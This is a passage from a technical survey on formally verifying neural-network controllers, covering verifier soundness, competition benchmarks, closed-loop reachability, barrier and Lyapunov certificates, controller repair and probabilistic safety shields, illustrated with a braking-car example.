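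These results are encouraging for causal control policies that take only a few measured quantities as input, as the ACAS Xu networks do. The leading tools can readily verify a policy network that receives the speed, the gap and a yes-or-no signal for a queue. They could prove, for example, that it brakes whenever the signal is on. Whether braking prevents a collision depends on the rest of the causal model, which the network's weights do not contain.

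### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs that may contain bugs, and even one without bugs must account for rounding. Most verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations and on the hardware. Rounding affects both the bounds the verifier computes and the network's output when it runs on the car's computer.

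In the two-unit example, the proved minimum of 1 is far enough above zero that rounding does not matter. If the minimum had been only a ten-millionth above zero, rounding might still have made the network in the car produce a negative output. Engineers can guard against this by requiring the minimum to exceed zero by a set margin. Some verifiers also account for rounding, and PyRAT's developers state that its bounds do so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

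Rounding also makes counterexamples difficult to judge. In earlier years, the organisers of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the conditions within a small tolerance. A property could be true for all permitted inputs but false for inputs slightly outside them, so one tool could correctly prove the property while another found a counterexample that the rules allowed.

Under the new rule for 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found the counterexample receives full points, but no other tool loses any. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since the reference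 run also involves rounding and another computer might give a different result in borderline cases.

In a benchmark on adaptive cruise control with 50 properties, α,β-CROWN reported 34 as proved and 16 as violated, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 as violated. They must therefore have refuted at least one property that α,β-CROWN reported as proved, yet no tool received a penalty. A near-violation within the tolerance would explain this. Whether such a controller is safe depends on whether the engineers built a margin into the property.

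An unsound proof goes unpenalized if no other tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks are designed to expose such proofs. SAT ReLU consists of 100 random 3SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, which its developer converted into networks much as in the NP-completeness proof. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and one other tool answered all 100 correctly. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its developers hid from the usual search methods. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN received one, although its own team had designed the benchmark.

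On other benchmarks, a high score is weaker evidence. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, received credit for proving all 200 properties in a benchmark of vision transformers, a more complex type of image network, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT may have a much better method, but the result doesn't establish this because the benchmark's developers had removed almost all the properties with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, and ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

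SobolBox evaluates the network at many sample points, then searches from the most extreme results for more extreme ones. It reports a property as proved if it finds no output that violates it. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox received full credit for 115 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, needs a verifier whose method is sound, and a count of correct answers does not establish soundness.

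Independent checking would reduce the need to trust the verifier. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists has no comparable check unless the verifier also records a proof. For the two-unit network, the proof would need only the ranges from −2 to 0 and from 0 to 2, with a linear bound for each. A separate program would then confirm that the two ranges cover all inputs and that both bounds hold. For a large network, the proof may have a vast number of parts. Ladner and colleagues cite research dating back to 2022 on verifiers that produce such proofs, and list requiring them as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, engineers can run two verifiers built on different methods, which protects against bugs in either but not against assumptions that both share.

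### Cameras and missing specifications

Proving that a network meets a requirement takes a mathematical description of the inputs the requirement covers, and faster verifiers will not supply one for camera images. "Brake if the gap is under 20 metres" is already a formula if the gap is an input. "Brake if there is a pedestrian ahead" can't be written as a formula about pixels, because nobody can specify which combinations of brightness values show a pedestrian.

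Most work therefore starts from a recorded image whose content is known and considers small changes to it. Such proofs are useful because learned policies are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, as Manganaris and colleagues note. These are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to cause an error. The results in the competition vary widely:

| Benchmark | Permitted change | Best result |
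|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign recognition | Bounded change to every pixel | 36 of 45 properties refuted, none proved |
| Object detection with a reduced network | Bounded change to every pixel | 66 of 72 proved |
| Indoor object recognition | Tiny camera movement | 93 of 100 proved, 6 refuted |

The camera movements in the indoor benchmark are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A camera on a moving car shifts far more between two frames. Each proof also covers only small variations of one recorded image, so it does not apply to a pedestrian in different clothes on another street. If the network misclassifies the original image, robustness only means that it makes the same mistake on those variations.

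The alternative is to put a generative model, a network that produces images, in front of the controller. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark based on a controller that uses camera images to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. The controller's developers connected it to a generator that they had trained to produce such images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two "latent" variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. Because the network computes the pixels internally, engineers can specify a range of positions and headings, and the verifier covers every image that the generator produces from that range.

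The properties in this benchmark come from a method that approximates the controller with a simple linear formula in each region of positions and headings. These formulas are much easier to combine with the aircraft's equations of motion than the original network is. Each property requires the controller's output to stay within a given distance of the formula for one region. Eight sound tools solved all 60 tasks, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

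A similar benchmark is closer to the braking example. A generator network receives a distance and four latent variables and produces an image of a vehicle that far ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The property is that the estimate stays within a tolerance of the input distance. Of 21 such properties, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 8 and refuted 12. Either network could be the cause of a refutation, since the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance or the second network may have produced a wrong estimate from a correct image.

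A related weakness is that the proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce, and we can only assume that these include everything a real camera might record. Two latent variables may capture the time of day and the state of the taxiway, but the generator is unlikely to produce snow if its training images contained none. Ghalan and colleagues instead blended clear and disturbed images of the same spot, which is more limited but ties each set of inputs to two specific images. In both approaches, the description of the images becomes part of the world model, and the proof depends on it as much as on the causal graph.

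### When a network estimates a variable in the causal graph

The policy of braking early only for queues assumed a sensor that detects every queue. In a real car, the sensor would probably be a camera and a neural network, and the policy would respond to the network's estimate. The causal graph therefore has to include the estimate as a separate variable with its own mechanism. The queue influences the estimate, which influences the action.

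Suppose the network misses a proportion m of queues and the car coasts toward those. False alarms do not affect the collision rate, because both actions are equally safe on a clear road. The rate is then

0.20 × [(1 − m) × 0.005 + m × 0.10] + 0.80 × 0.001

With m = 0, this gives the familiar 0.18%. With m = 5%, it gives 0.28%. The calculation assumes that the network is no more likely to miss a queue when missing it is especially dangerous. Fog makes this assumption doubtful, because it hides the queue from the camera and also leaves less time to react. Suppose there is fog in 10% of encounters, whether or not there is a queue:

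| | Fog | No fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network misses a queue | 41% | 1% | 5% |
| Collision if the car coasts toward a queue | 55% | 5% | 10% |

The averages are the same as before, but the misses now occur mostly where they do the most harm. In 2.3% of encounters with a queue, the car fails to detect the queue and hits it, compared with 0.5% if misses and danger were unrelated. The overall collision rate rises to 0.64%, more than twice the earlier estimate. Fog is now a common cause of the action and the outcome, and it affects the action only through the perception network. No proof about the policy network would reveal the problem, because that network responds correctly to the estimate it receives.

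Verifying the perception network can supply part of what is missing. If a verifier proves that an estimate is always within a given distance of the true value, engineers can widen the policy's inputs by that amount and check the policy again. In the two-unit example, a car one unit above the reference speed should decelerate at 5 metres per second squared. If its estimate of x can be wrong by half a unit, the network may receive anything from 0.5 to 1.5 and the deceleration may be as low as 3, so the engineers would have to show that 3 is enough. The bound holds in fog as well as in clear weather if the model of the images includes fog. If no bound can be proved, engineers can use measured error rates, as Peper and colleagues did, but they then need a separate rate for each condition that also affects the danger.

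Camera images also weaken the guarantee that a causal mask provides. An image contains the queue, the brake lights, the road signs and the weather, and the estimate of "queue ahead" may depend on any of them. A graph in which only the queue has an arrow into the estimate is therefore correct only if the perception network's estimate does not depend directly on anything else in the image, and engineers cannot confirm this from the architecture.

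A generator allows a partial test if it has separate inputs for the queue and for the surroundings. A verifier can then hold the queue fixed, vary everything else and bound the change in the estimate. This is an intervention on the surroundings within the generator, so a narrow bound would support leaving out the arrow from the surroundings to the estimate. But the generator learns from recorded images, which contain the same spurious associations that the perception network learned. If every queue in the training images has its brake lights on, the generator may never draw a queue without them, in which case verification cannot show whether the network recognises the queue or only the lights.

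## Proving the closed loop of controller and plant safe

A verifier can prove that the two-unit network from the previous section always outputs a deceleration of at least 1 metre per second squared when there is a queue ahead, but a car with this network can still hit the queue. Suppose the reference speed is 15 metres per second, and the car is travelling at that speed when it detects a queue 60 metres ahead. If the network outputs a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 112.5 metres to stop, so it reaches the queue at about 10 metres per second.

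The proof covers one output at one moment, but whether the car stops in time depends on a sequence of outputs, each of which changes the speed and gap that the network receives next. Control engineers call the controlled machine and its surroundings the plant, and the plant and controller together the closed loop. In a causal model, the plant consists of the mechanisms that produce the next state from the present state, the action and the random factors. To prove the loop safe, engineers can compute the states it can reach, step by step, or find a function of the state that rules out ever reaching an unsafe one.

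A smaller system is enough to show how both methods work. Let x be a car's deviation from the gap it should keep, in units of 10 metres. At each step the controller outputs a correction u = −0.5x, and the plant adds the correction and a disturbance w from the vehicle ahead:

next x = x + u + w = 0.5x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1

The safety requirement is that x always stays between −1 and 1.

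### Computing reachable sets

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states, computes every state the system can enter in one step, and then repeats the calculation from those states. If x starts within r of zero, it will be within 0.5r + 0.1 of zero after one step. Starting from r = 0.1, the bound grows to 0.15, then to 0.175, and approaches 0.2 without reaching it.

With a neural controller and a nonlinear plant, computing the exact set of reachable states is usually intractable, so tools compute a larger set that certainly contains it, called an over-approximation. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, explain by induction why this is sound. If the computed set at one step contains every state the system can be in, then the set computed from it contains every possible state at the next step. The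 requirement is therefore proved up to the last step if no computed set includes an unsafe state. If one does, the verdict is "unknown", because the system may be unsafe or the computed sets may be too large.

Over-approximation accumulates because each step starts from the enlarged set of the step before. Suppose a tool computes the range of the controller's output but doesn't track which output belongs to which state. For x within r of zero, it computes that u is within 0.5r of zero. Adding the separate ranges of x, u and w gives a bound of 1.5r + 0.1 instead of 0.5r + 0.1. The larger bound allows for corrections that increase the deviation, which the controller never outputs.

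| Step | True bound on the deviation | Bound from separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 0.194 | 1.319 |

At the fourth step the computed set crosses the safety limit, so the proof fails even though the system's actual state never reaches a fifth of that limit. Linear bounds like those used inside network verifiers avoid most of this error because they bound the controller's output as a function of the state. If a tool proves that a neural controller's output is always within 0.02 of −0.5x, a bound of r on the state becomes 0.5r + 0.12 after each step, which settles at 0.24.

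The shape of the computed sets is another source of error. For example, a system with two state variables might rotate a square set of states by 45 degrees at every step, so that the set returns to where it began after eight steps. A tool that draws an upright square around the set after each step widens it by a factor of about 1.41 every time, and ends with a square 16 times as wide as the true set.

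Many tools therefore use more flexible shapes. A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval, the remainder, that covers the approximation error. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) applies Taylor models to a planar quadrotor with six state variables and a pole-balancing cart with four. Both controllers choose each action by running several steps of gradient descent on a cost function, and the verifier has to follow those steps too. For the cart, one component of the gradient is a fraction with 31,158 terms in its numerator. Remainders grow quickly in such calculations because multiplying two Taylor models multiplies each remainder by the range of the other polynomial. When a remainder becomes large, the method replaces the polynomial and its remainder with a slightly larger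 polynomial set, whose later movement it can track more precisely. Le and colleagues proved that both systems reach a small box around the target from a range of starting states. Their analysis covers five seconds, or 50 control steps.

Xie and Alanwar trace some failed proofs to the Taylor polynomials, which are fitted at one point and, for some functions, are accurate only near it. For 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 gives bounds that are 30 million times too wide. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole range, gives bounds that are 1.3 times too wide. Controllers that switch smoothly but sharply between modes cause the same problem, which is worst at the states where they switch. A policy that changes from coasting to braking could therefore be hardest to verify at the switch, where its behavior matters most. In their experiments,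 using Chebyshev polynomials changed some verdicts from "unknown" to "proven" for the same systems.

A tool can also analyse all the steps together. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) joins one copy of the controller and plant per time step into a single graph, so that bounds on a late state can be expressed in terms of the starting state. If the bounds are too loose, the algorithm splits the range of a state variable at any time step, or the phase of a unit in any copy of the controller. The paper reports significant improvements over existing tools, but the graph grows with every step.

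Each of these calculations covers a limited number of steps, unless the set computed at one step lies inside the set from the step before. In that case, the system can never leave the earlier set. The system in the example starts within 0.3 of zero and is within 0.25 after one step, so computing one step is enough to prove it safe forever.

### Closed loops in competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify dynamical systems, and one of its categories covers neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's edition, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. Three of these show the typical scale:

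| Benchmark | State variables | Requirement | Control steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds | 50 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | Reach a small target region within 10 seconds | 50 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | Keep every variable between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds | 20 |

The cruise control benchmark resembles the braking example. Two cars are driving at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres apart, when the front car slows down. A network with five layers of 20 units controls the rear car's acceleration. The rear car must stay at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel at its own speed behind the front car, which is about 52 metres at the start. A proof covers every starting state in the given ranges, but the ranges are narrow (0.2 metres per second for each car's speed), and the front car brakes in one prescribed way.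 The proof does not cover harder braking or a third car that cuts in.

The tools do not all analyse the same loop. The benchmark controllers update their output at fixed intervals and hold it in between, whereas immrax treats the controller as reacting continuously. A proof from immrax therefore needs a further argument before it applies to a controller that updates ten times a second. The organisers supply the plants as equations, so the competition does not test whether those equations are right.

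### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A certificate function replaces the chain of reachable sets with a condition on a single step, which a verifier checks once for every state in a region. A barrier function h is zero or positive on a set that includes all the starting states, and negative at every unsafe state. Li and colleagues give the remaining condition for a system that changes continuously:

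∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α h(x), wherever h(x) ≥ 0

Here f gives the rate of change of the state x under the policy π, ∇h is the slope of h, and α is a positive constant. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. At the edge of the set, h is zero, so the condition forbids any further fall and the system cannot cross the edge. For a system that moves in steps, the corresponding condition is

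h(next x) ≥ (1 − α) h(x), with α greater than 0 and at most 1

In the example, h(x) = 0.2 − |x| is a barrier function for starting states within 0.2 of zero. The next deviation is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, so

h(next x) ≥ 0.2 − 0.5|x| − 0.1 = 0.5 (0.2 − |x|) = 0.5 h(x)

The condition holds with α = 0.5, so the set of states within 0.2 of zero is invariant. Once the system is in this set, it stays there for all time.

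A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

V(next x) − V(x) ≤ −κ V(x), for some κ greater than 0

or, in continuous time, ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κ V(x). Every step removes at least a fraction κ of V, so V shrinks towards zero and the state approaches the target. Without the disturbance, V(x) = x² works for the example with κ = 0.75, because halving x leaves a quarter of x². With the disturbance, the system settles near the target but keeps moving.

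Li and colleagues put the certificate, the policy and the plant into one computation graph, so the verifier only has to determine the sign of the result. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets, but the region in which V is below some level ρ is rarely a box. They therefore check, for every state in a surrounding box, that either V(x) is at least ρ, or V falls by the required amount and the next state is still in the box. Both sides of the Lyapunov condition also approach zero near the target, where even slightly loose bounds can prevent a proof. The usual remedy is to leave out a small region around the target and prove that the system enters it and stays there.

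Ladner and colleagues describe two VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks that test certificates of this kind. The first, cersyve, has 12 networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each combines a learned safety certificate with the policy, the safety constraints and the dynamics of a control task with two to six state variables. The verifier must show, for the whole bounded state space, that every state the certificate marks as safe meets the constraints and that the system cannot leave this set of states. The time limits average about a minute and a half per task. The second, LSNC-ReLU, has 80 tasks about a planar quadrotor with six state variables and only 275 network parameters in total. Each task concerns the system's stability in a random ring-shaped region where V lies between two levels, and has a time limit of about half a minute.

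State variables limit this approach more than parameters do, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of bins does in model checking. Branch-and-bound splits boxes only where necessary, but it still has to cover the whole region.

### Room for mechanism error

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark models the quadrotor's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations. A stability proof therefore applies to that network. To apply it to an aircraft, engineers need a bound on the difference between the network and the aircraft, and a proof that still holds for differences up to that bound.

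The amount of room is easy to calculate for the example. Suppose the learned mechanism can be wrong by up to e at each step, in either direction. The states within r of zero form an invariant set if

0.5r + 0.1 + e ≤ r, that is, r ≥ (0.1 + e)/0.5

| Largest mechanism error e | Radius of the smallest invariant set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2, beyond the safety limit |

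An invariant set fits inside the safety limit as long as e is at most 0.4, four times the disturbance. Li and colleagues give a general theorem of this form. It applies if V after each step is at most (1 − κ)V(x) plus a disturbance term no larger than v, v/κ is at most ρ, and the next state always lies in the verified box. A system that starts with V at or below ρ then stays there. With V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.5, v = 0.1 + e and ρ = 1, the theorem also gives a limit of 0.4 on e.

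The largest acceptable error depends on how strongly the controller corrects deviations. If the controller removed only a fifth of the deviation at each step instead of half, the limit would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Engineers who expect an inaccurate plant model can therefore choose a controller that tolerates a larger error.

The value of e must hold for every state within the safety limit. A low average error on test data does not establish this, because a learned mechanism is likely to be least accurate in states that are rare in the data, which often include the dangerous ones. The margin also does not cover a cause missing from the graph unless its effect is smaller than e.

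Where the error enters the calculation also matters. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a tool that computes reachable sets for learned plant models and learned controllers, fast enough to use while a robot plans. Shen and Chou tested it on quadrotors and on pushing a T-shaped object, including with real hardware, and on systems with up to 72 dimensions. For planning, they represent sensing errors, modelling errors and disturbances together as uncertainty about the starting state. In the example, a starting error of 0.4 shrinks to 0.025 after four steps, while an error of 0.4 that recurs at every step can build up to almost 0.8. Uncertainty about the starting state is therefore a poor substitute for a bound on the mechanism's error.

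Shen and Chou also penalize large reachable sets during training. For a controller, this encourages policies that dampen disturbances. For a plant model, the penalty is riskier because it could favour a model that dampens disturbances more than the real plant does. The reachable sets would then shrink without the robot becoming any safer. The training also rewards accurate predictions, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

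### Training with counterexamples

Engineers can rarely find a certificate by hand for larger systems, so they often train a neural network to serve as one, sometimes together with the controller. In counterexample-guided training, the learner first fits the certificate to a sample of states, with a penalty for each state that violates the required inequalities. A verifier then searches the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data and train again. Training ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists.

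This loop does not always end. Suppose the first candidate invariant set in the example is the set of states within 0.1 of zero. The verifier finds that x = 0.1 and w = 0.1 lead to 0.15. If the learner enlarges the set just enough to include 0.15, the next counterexample leads to 0.175, and the one after that to 0.1875. Like the exact reachable sets, the candidates approach 0.2 but never reach it. If the learner instead enlarges the first set to include all states within 0.3 of zero, it succeeds immediately.

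Li and colleagues note that training with counterexamples alone usually needs a specially designed starting point, and that the resulting networks may be hard to verify even if they are correct. They recommend certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds as the training objective. The region is divided into boxes, the verifier computes a lower bound on the required inequality for each box, and training adjusts the networks to raise any negative bounds. Boxes whose bounds stay negative are split further. For a planar quadrotor, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained with counterexamples alone.

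### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails because the controller really is unsafe, changing its last action before the accident may not help. The braking network can output a deceleration of at most 5 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs at least 22.5 metres to stop. If the queue is 20 metres away, no available action can prevent a collision. The controller's mistake was braking gently when the queue was still 60 metres away.

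Retraining the controller might correct this, but it changes the policy everywhere and can introduce new failures. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the failed reachability analysis to find which earlier actions to change. The method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one action for each cell.

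ReachECO computes reachable boxes until it finds one in which the controller's action could lead to an unsafe state. It then looks for a different action for that box. If none is safe, it goes back one step and looks for an action that allows the system to stay safe for two steps, whichever of the possible next boxes the system enters. If that also fails, it goes back another step and requires three safe steps, and so on. Once it has shown that no action from a state can avoid a violation, it treats that state as unsafe.

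Different failures can require different actions in the same cell, so the program has to find changes that satisfy all the requirements together. It also has to recompute the reachable sets after each repair, because a new action can take the system to states it never visited before. The process ends with a proof up to a chosen horizon, a proof for unlimited time if one reachable set lies inside the previous one, or the result "unknown".

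Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always finishes and that any controller it certifies is safe in the plant model. If the search tries every available action, it also finds a repair whenever one exists, within the precision of the computed boxes. They repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks: adaptive cruise control, docking and driving. Their controllers convert exactly into logic circuits, so each repair is a local patch that leaves the action in all other cells unchanged. But the plant model determines which cells need a patch, so an error in the model can put a patch in the wrong place.

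### Interventions as changes to a computation graph

An SCM with neural mechanisms is already a computation graph in the sense that Li and colleagues define: a diagram without cycles in which each node calculates a value from the nodes that point to it. A verifier for such graphs could therefore answer questions about interventions. The following encoding is a construction from the two definitions and not an established method:

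| Structural causal model | Computation graph |
|---|---|
| Random factor | Input node with a permitted range |
| Mechanism | Nodes of the neural network that computes the variable |
| do(A = a) | Constant node in place of the mechanism for A, with no incoming arrows |
| New policy | Policy network in place of the mechanism for A |

For the braking car, the original mechanism for A describes how human drivers respond to a queue. The encoding replaces that mechanism with the controller, so errors in the driver model no longer affect the result. It leaves the mechanisms for the speed, the gap and the collision unchanged, and the verifier bounds the outcome over all permitted values of the random factors.

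Published work comes close to this. Akinwande and colleagues build a graph with the same form as an SCM in which the policy replaces the action's mechanism at every time step and the disturbances are the random factors, but their plants are known equations. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) treat both the plant and the controller as recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, and join them into a single network. They compute its exact reachable sets, including backward ones, which contain all the starting states that lead to a given outcome. If the exact calculation becomes too large, the method replaces some ReLU units with looser bounds. Neither work represents separate causal mechanisms or mentions interventions.

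The construction extends to counterfactuals by putting two copies of the SCM in the graph, one with the recorded policy and one with the new policy, which would share the input nodes for the random factors. One would then prove that whenever the first copy reproduces the recorded case, the second stays safe. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original input format for VNN-COMP could not express properties that apply a network more than once. Version 2.0, released in 2026, removes this limitation.

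Such a proof must hold for every permitted value of the random factors, so rare, unavoidable accidents can make it impossible. In the braking example, 0.1% of encounters on a clear road end in a collision whatever the car does. If the permitted range includes the events that cause those collisions, no policy passes. Engineers can instead choose a narrower range that contains the random factors in at least 99% of encounters and prove that the car never collides within it. The collision probability is then at most 1%, the limit in the original requirement. The 99% figure comes from the probability distribution in the SCM, so the verifier has to take it as given.

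## Shields and run-time monitors

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and prove that a much smaller component, called a shield, keeps it safe. While the car is driving, the shield checks each action the network proposes and replaces those that are too risky. The proof covers the shield and its model of the surroundings. It holds for any network, whatever its size, even after retraining.

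### Building a shield

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the construction. Engineers start from an MDP and drop every state variable that has no bearing on the safety requirement, which can make the model much smaller. A model checker then computes a risk for each state s and action a:

risk(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, do(a)) · m(s′)

Here m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′, so the formula assumes that the system takes the safest actions from then on. The shield admits an action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold. If no action meets the threshold, the shield admits only the least risky ones. A pre-shield gives the network a list of admitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the network choose any action and replaces a rejected one with a fallback, such as braking.

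For a braking car with a queue sensor and a threshold of 1%, the result is a short table:

| State | Risk of coasting | Risk of braking early | Admitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue ahead | 10% | 0.5% | Brake early |
| No queue | 0.1% | 0.1% | Both |

Any network behind this shield collides in 0.18% of encounters, even one that always tries to coast.

Pranger and Könighofer's tool, TempestPy, computes such tables and connects the shield to standard software for reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and error. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents rarely fell in and learned the task early. An unshielded agent also learned reasonably well but fell in throughout training. The tool lists every state, so it handles only small models. Its developers consider building a faithful model the main remaining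 obstacle.

### A shield built on the wrong graph

A shield removes the need to verify the network, but the shield still needs a correct model. Suppose the engineers use the graph that omits the queue. The model then has a single "approaching" state, in which the risk estimated from the logs is 0.37% for coasting and 0.38% for braking early. With a threshold of 1%, the shield allows both actions, and a network that always coasts will collide in 2.08% of encounters.

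A stricter threshold can make the car more dangerous. At a threshold of 0.375%, coasting passes but braking early does not, so the shield would override a network that had correctly learned to brake, raising the collision rate from 0.18% to 2.08%. At still lower thresholds, neither action passes, and the shield picks coasting as the less risky of the two.

### The risk of a step and the risk of a run

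Even with a correct model, a threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose a car has ten encounters, and at each one it can choose a slow option that is safe or a fast one that causes a collision with probability 1%. The permitted risk for the whole run is 5%, and the engineers set the shield's threshold to the same figure. The shield allows the fast option every time, because it computes a risk of 1% by assuming that the car will choose the slow option from then on. A network that always chooses the fast option collides during the run with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

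One remedy is to give each step its own threshold and make the thresholds add up to no more than the permitted total. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) bases a safety theorem on this rule and also gives a decreasing series of thresholds that works for runs of any length. If the permitted total is 5%, ten equal thresholds of 0.5% would rule out the fast option. The decreasing series would start at 3.04% and 0.76%, so it would allow the fast option once.

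Their theorem also requires the fallback policy to meet the 5% limit from the start, but this is not enough if the fallback is risky. Suppose the first two thresholds are 2.5% each, and the only possible first action fails with probability 4%. If it succeeds, the shield may still admit an action with a risk of 2%, which brings the total to 5.9%. The fallback's risk therefore has to count towards the limit.

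Ideally, a shield would keep every network within the limit and never interfere with one that already meets it. A shield can do both if the limit is zero. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield can do both.

Their example, which limits the probability of a violation to 50%, shows why. The system moves to one of two states with equal probability, and in each state one action is safe and the other certainly causes a violation. A policy that picks the harmful action in only one state is acceptable because it causes a violation in half of all runs, but a policy that picks it in both exceeds the limit. When the policy picks the harmful action in one state, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other.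 If the shield allows the action, it has to block the harmful action in the other state, which interferes with acceptable policies that are harmful only there. If it blocks the action, it interferes with acceptable policies that are harmful only in the first state.

Heck and colleagues therefore keep the safety guarantee and accept some unnecessary interference. Their method starts with a shield that admits only the safest actions and goes through a log of proposed choices. It adds a choice if even the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. The shield can also grow during operation, but only between runs, because changes in the middle of a run would invalidate the guarantee. They tested the shields on a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignored safety, with a limit of 20%:

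| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of proposed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Limit on the risk each action adds | 24.0% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get around the impossibility result by requiring the policy to specify, along with each action, how it divides its remaining "violation budget" among the possible next states. In the example with two states, the policy would have to commit the whole budget to one of them in advance. In the driving example, the budget starts at 5% and falls to 4.04% after the first fast option, because 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404 = 0.05. The car can choose the fast option five times before the budget is too small for another.

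The extra output makes policies harder to train. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their simpler rule with ProbShield, an earlier budget method for known probabilities, on four tasks. Their rule achieved higher reward on all four, but on one its measured safety was 95.1%, below the required 96%.

### Uncertain and unknown probabilities

Heck and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply their budget to an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals, and compute how much of the budget each action uses under the worst probabilities in those intervals. They prove that every policy the shield allows meets the limit for any probabilities within the intervals. If the worst-case risks are computed exactly, the shield also does not exclude the best safe policy. If the intervals contain the true probabilities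 with 95% confidence, the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence.

The experiments covered two versions each of three simulated tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The robust shields met the limit at every sample size for which they could be built. In one version of a Pacman task, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Shields based on single estimates earned high rewards but often broke the limit when samples were small or moderate. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the theorem is stronger evidence of safety than the measured rates.

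Engineers can rule out transitions that never occurred in the data only if they know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each possible one.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy and the shield together. The method must be given the possible transitions, but it learns their probabilities from the agent's experience. After every 1,000 episodes, it updates the estimates and computes a new shield with PRISM. By default, the shield looks 100 steps ahead and allows an action if the worst-case risk over that period is at most 5%.

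This method gives weaker guarantees. The shield ignores risks that the agent has already taken, so it does not bound the risk of a whole run. Only one of the three ways of estimating the probabilities comes with a statistical guarantee, and it is not the default. The agent also takes a random, unchecked action in 5% of steps. Without these actions, an overcautious shield could block the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe.

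Both methods avoid the confounding in the driving logs, because Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action in every state from a simulator, and Brorholt and colleagues' agent chooses its actions without access to hidden variables. A braking car that learned in this way would find the true collision rate of 2.08% for coasting, even if its model had no queue, but it would collide about 21 times in 1,000 encounters while learning it. If the engineers computed the intervals from the drivers' logs instead, the robust shield would allow coasting with high confidence.

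### Fallback controllers and parametric proofs

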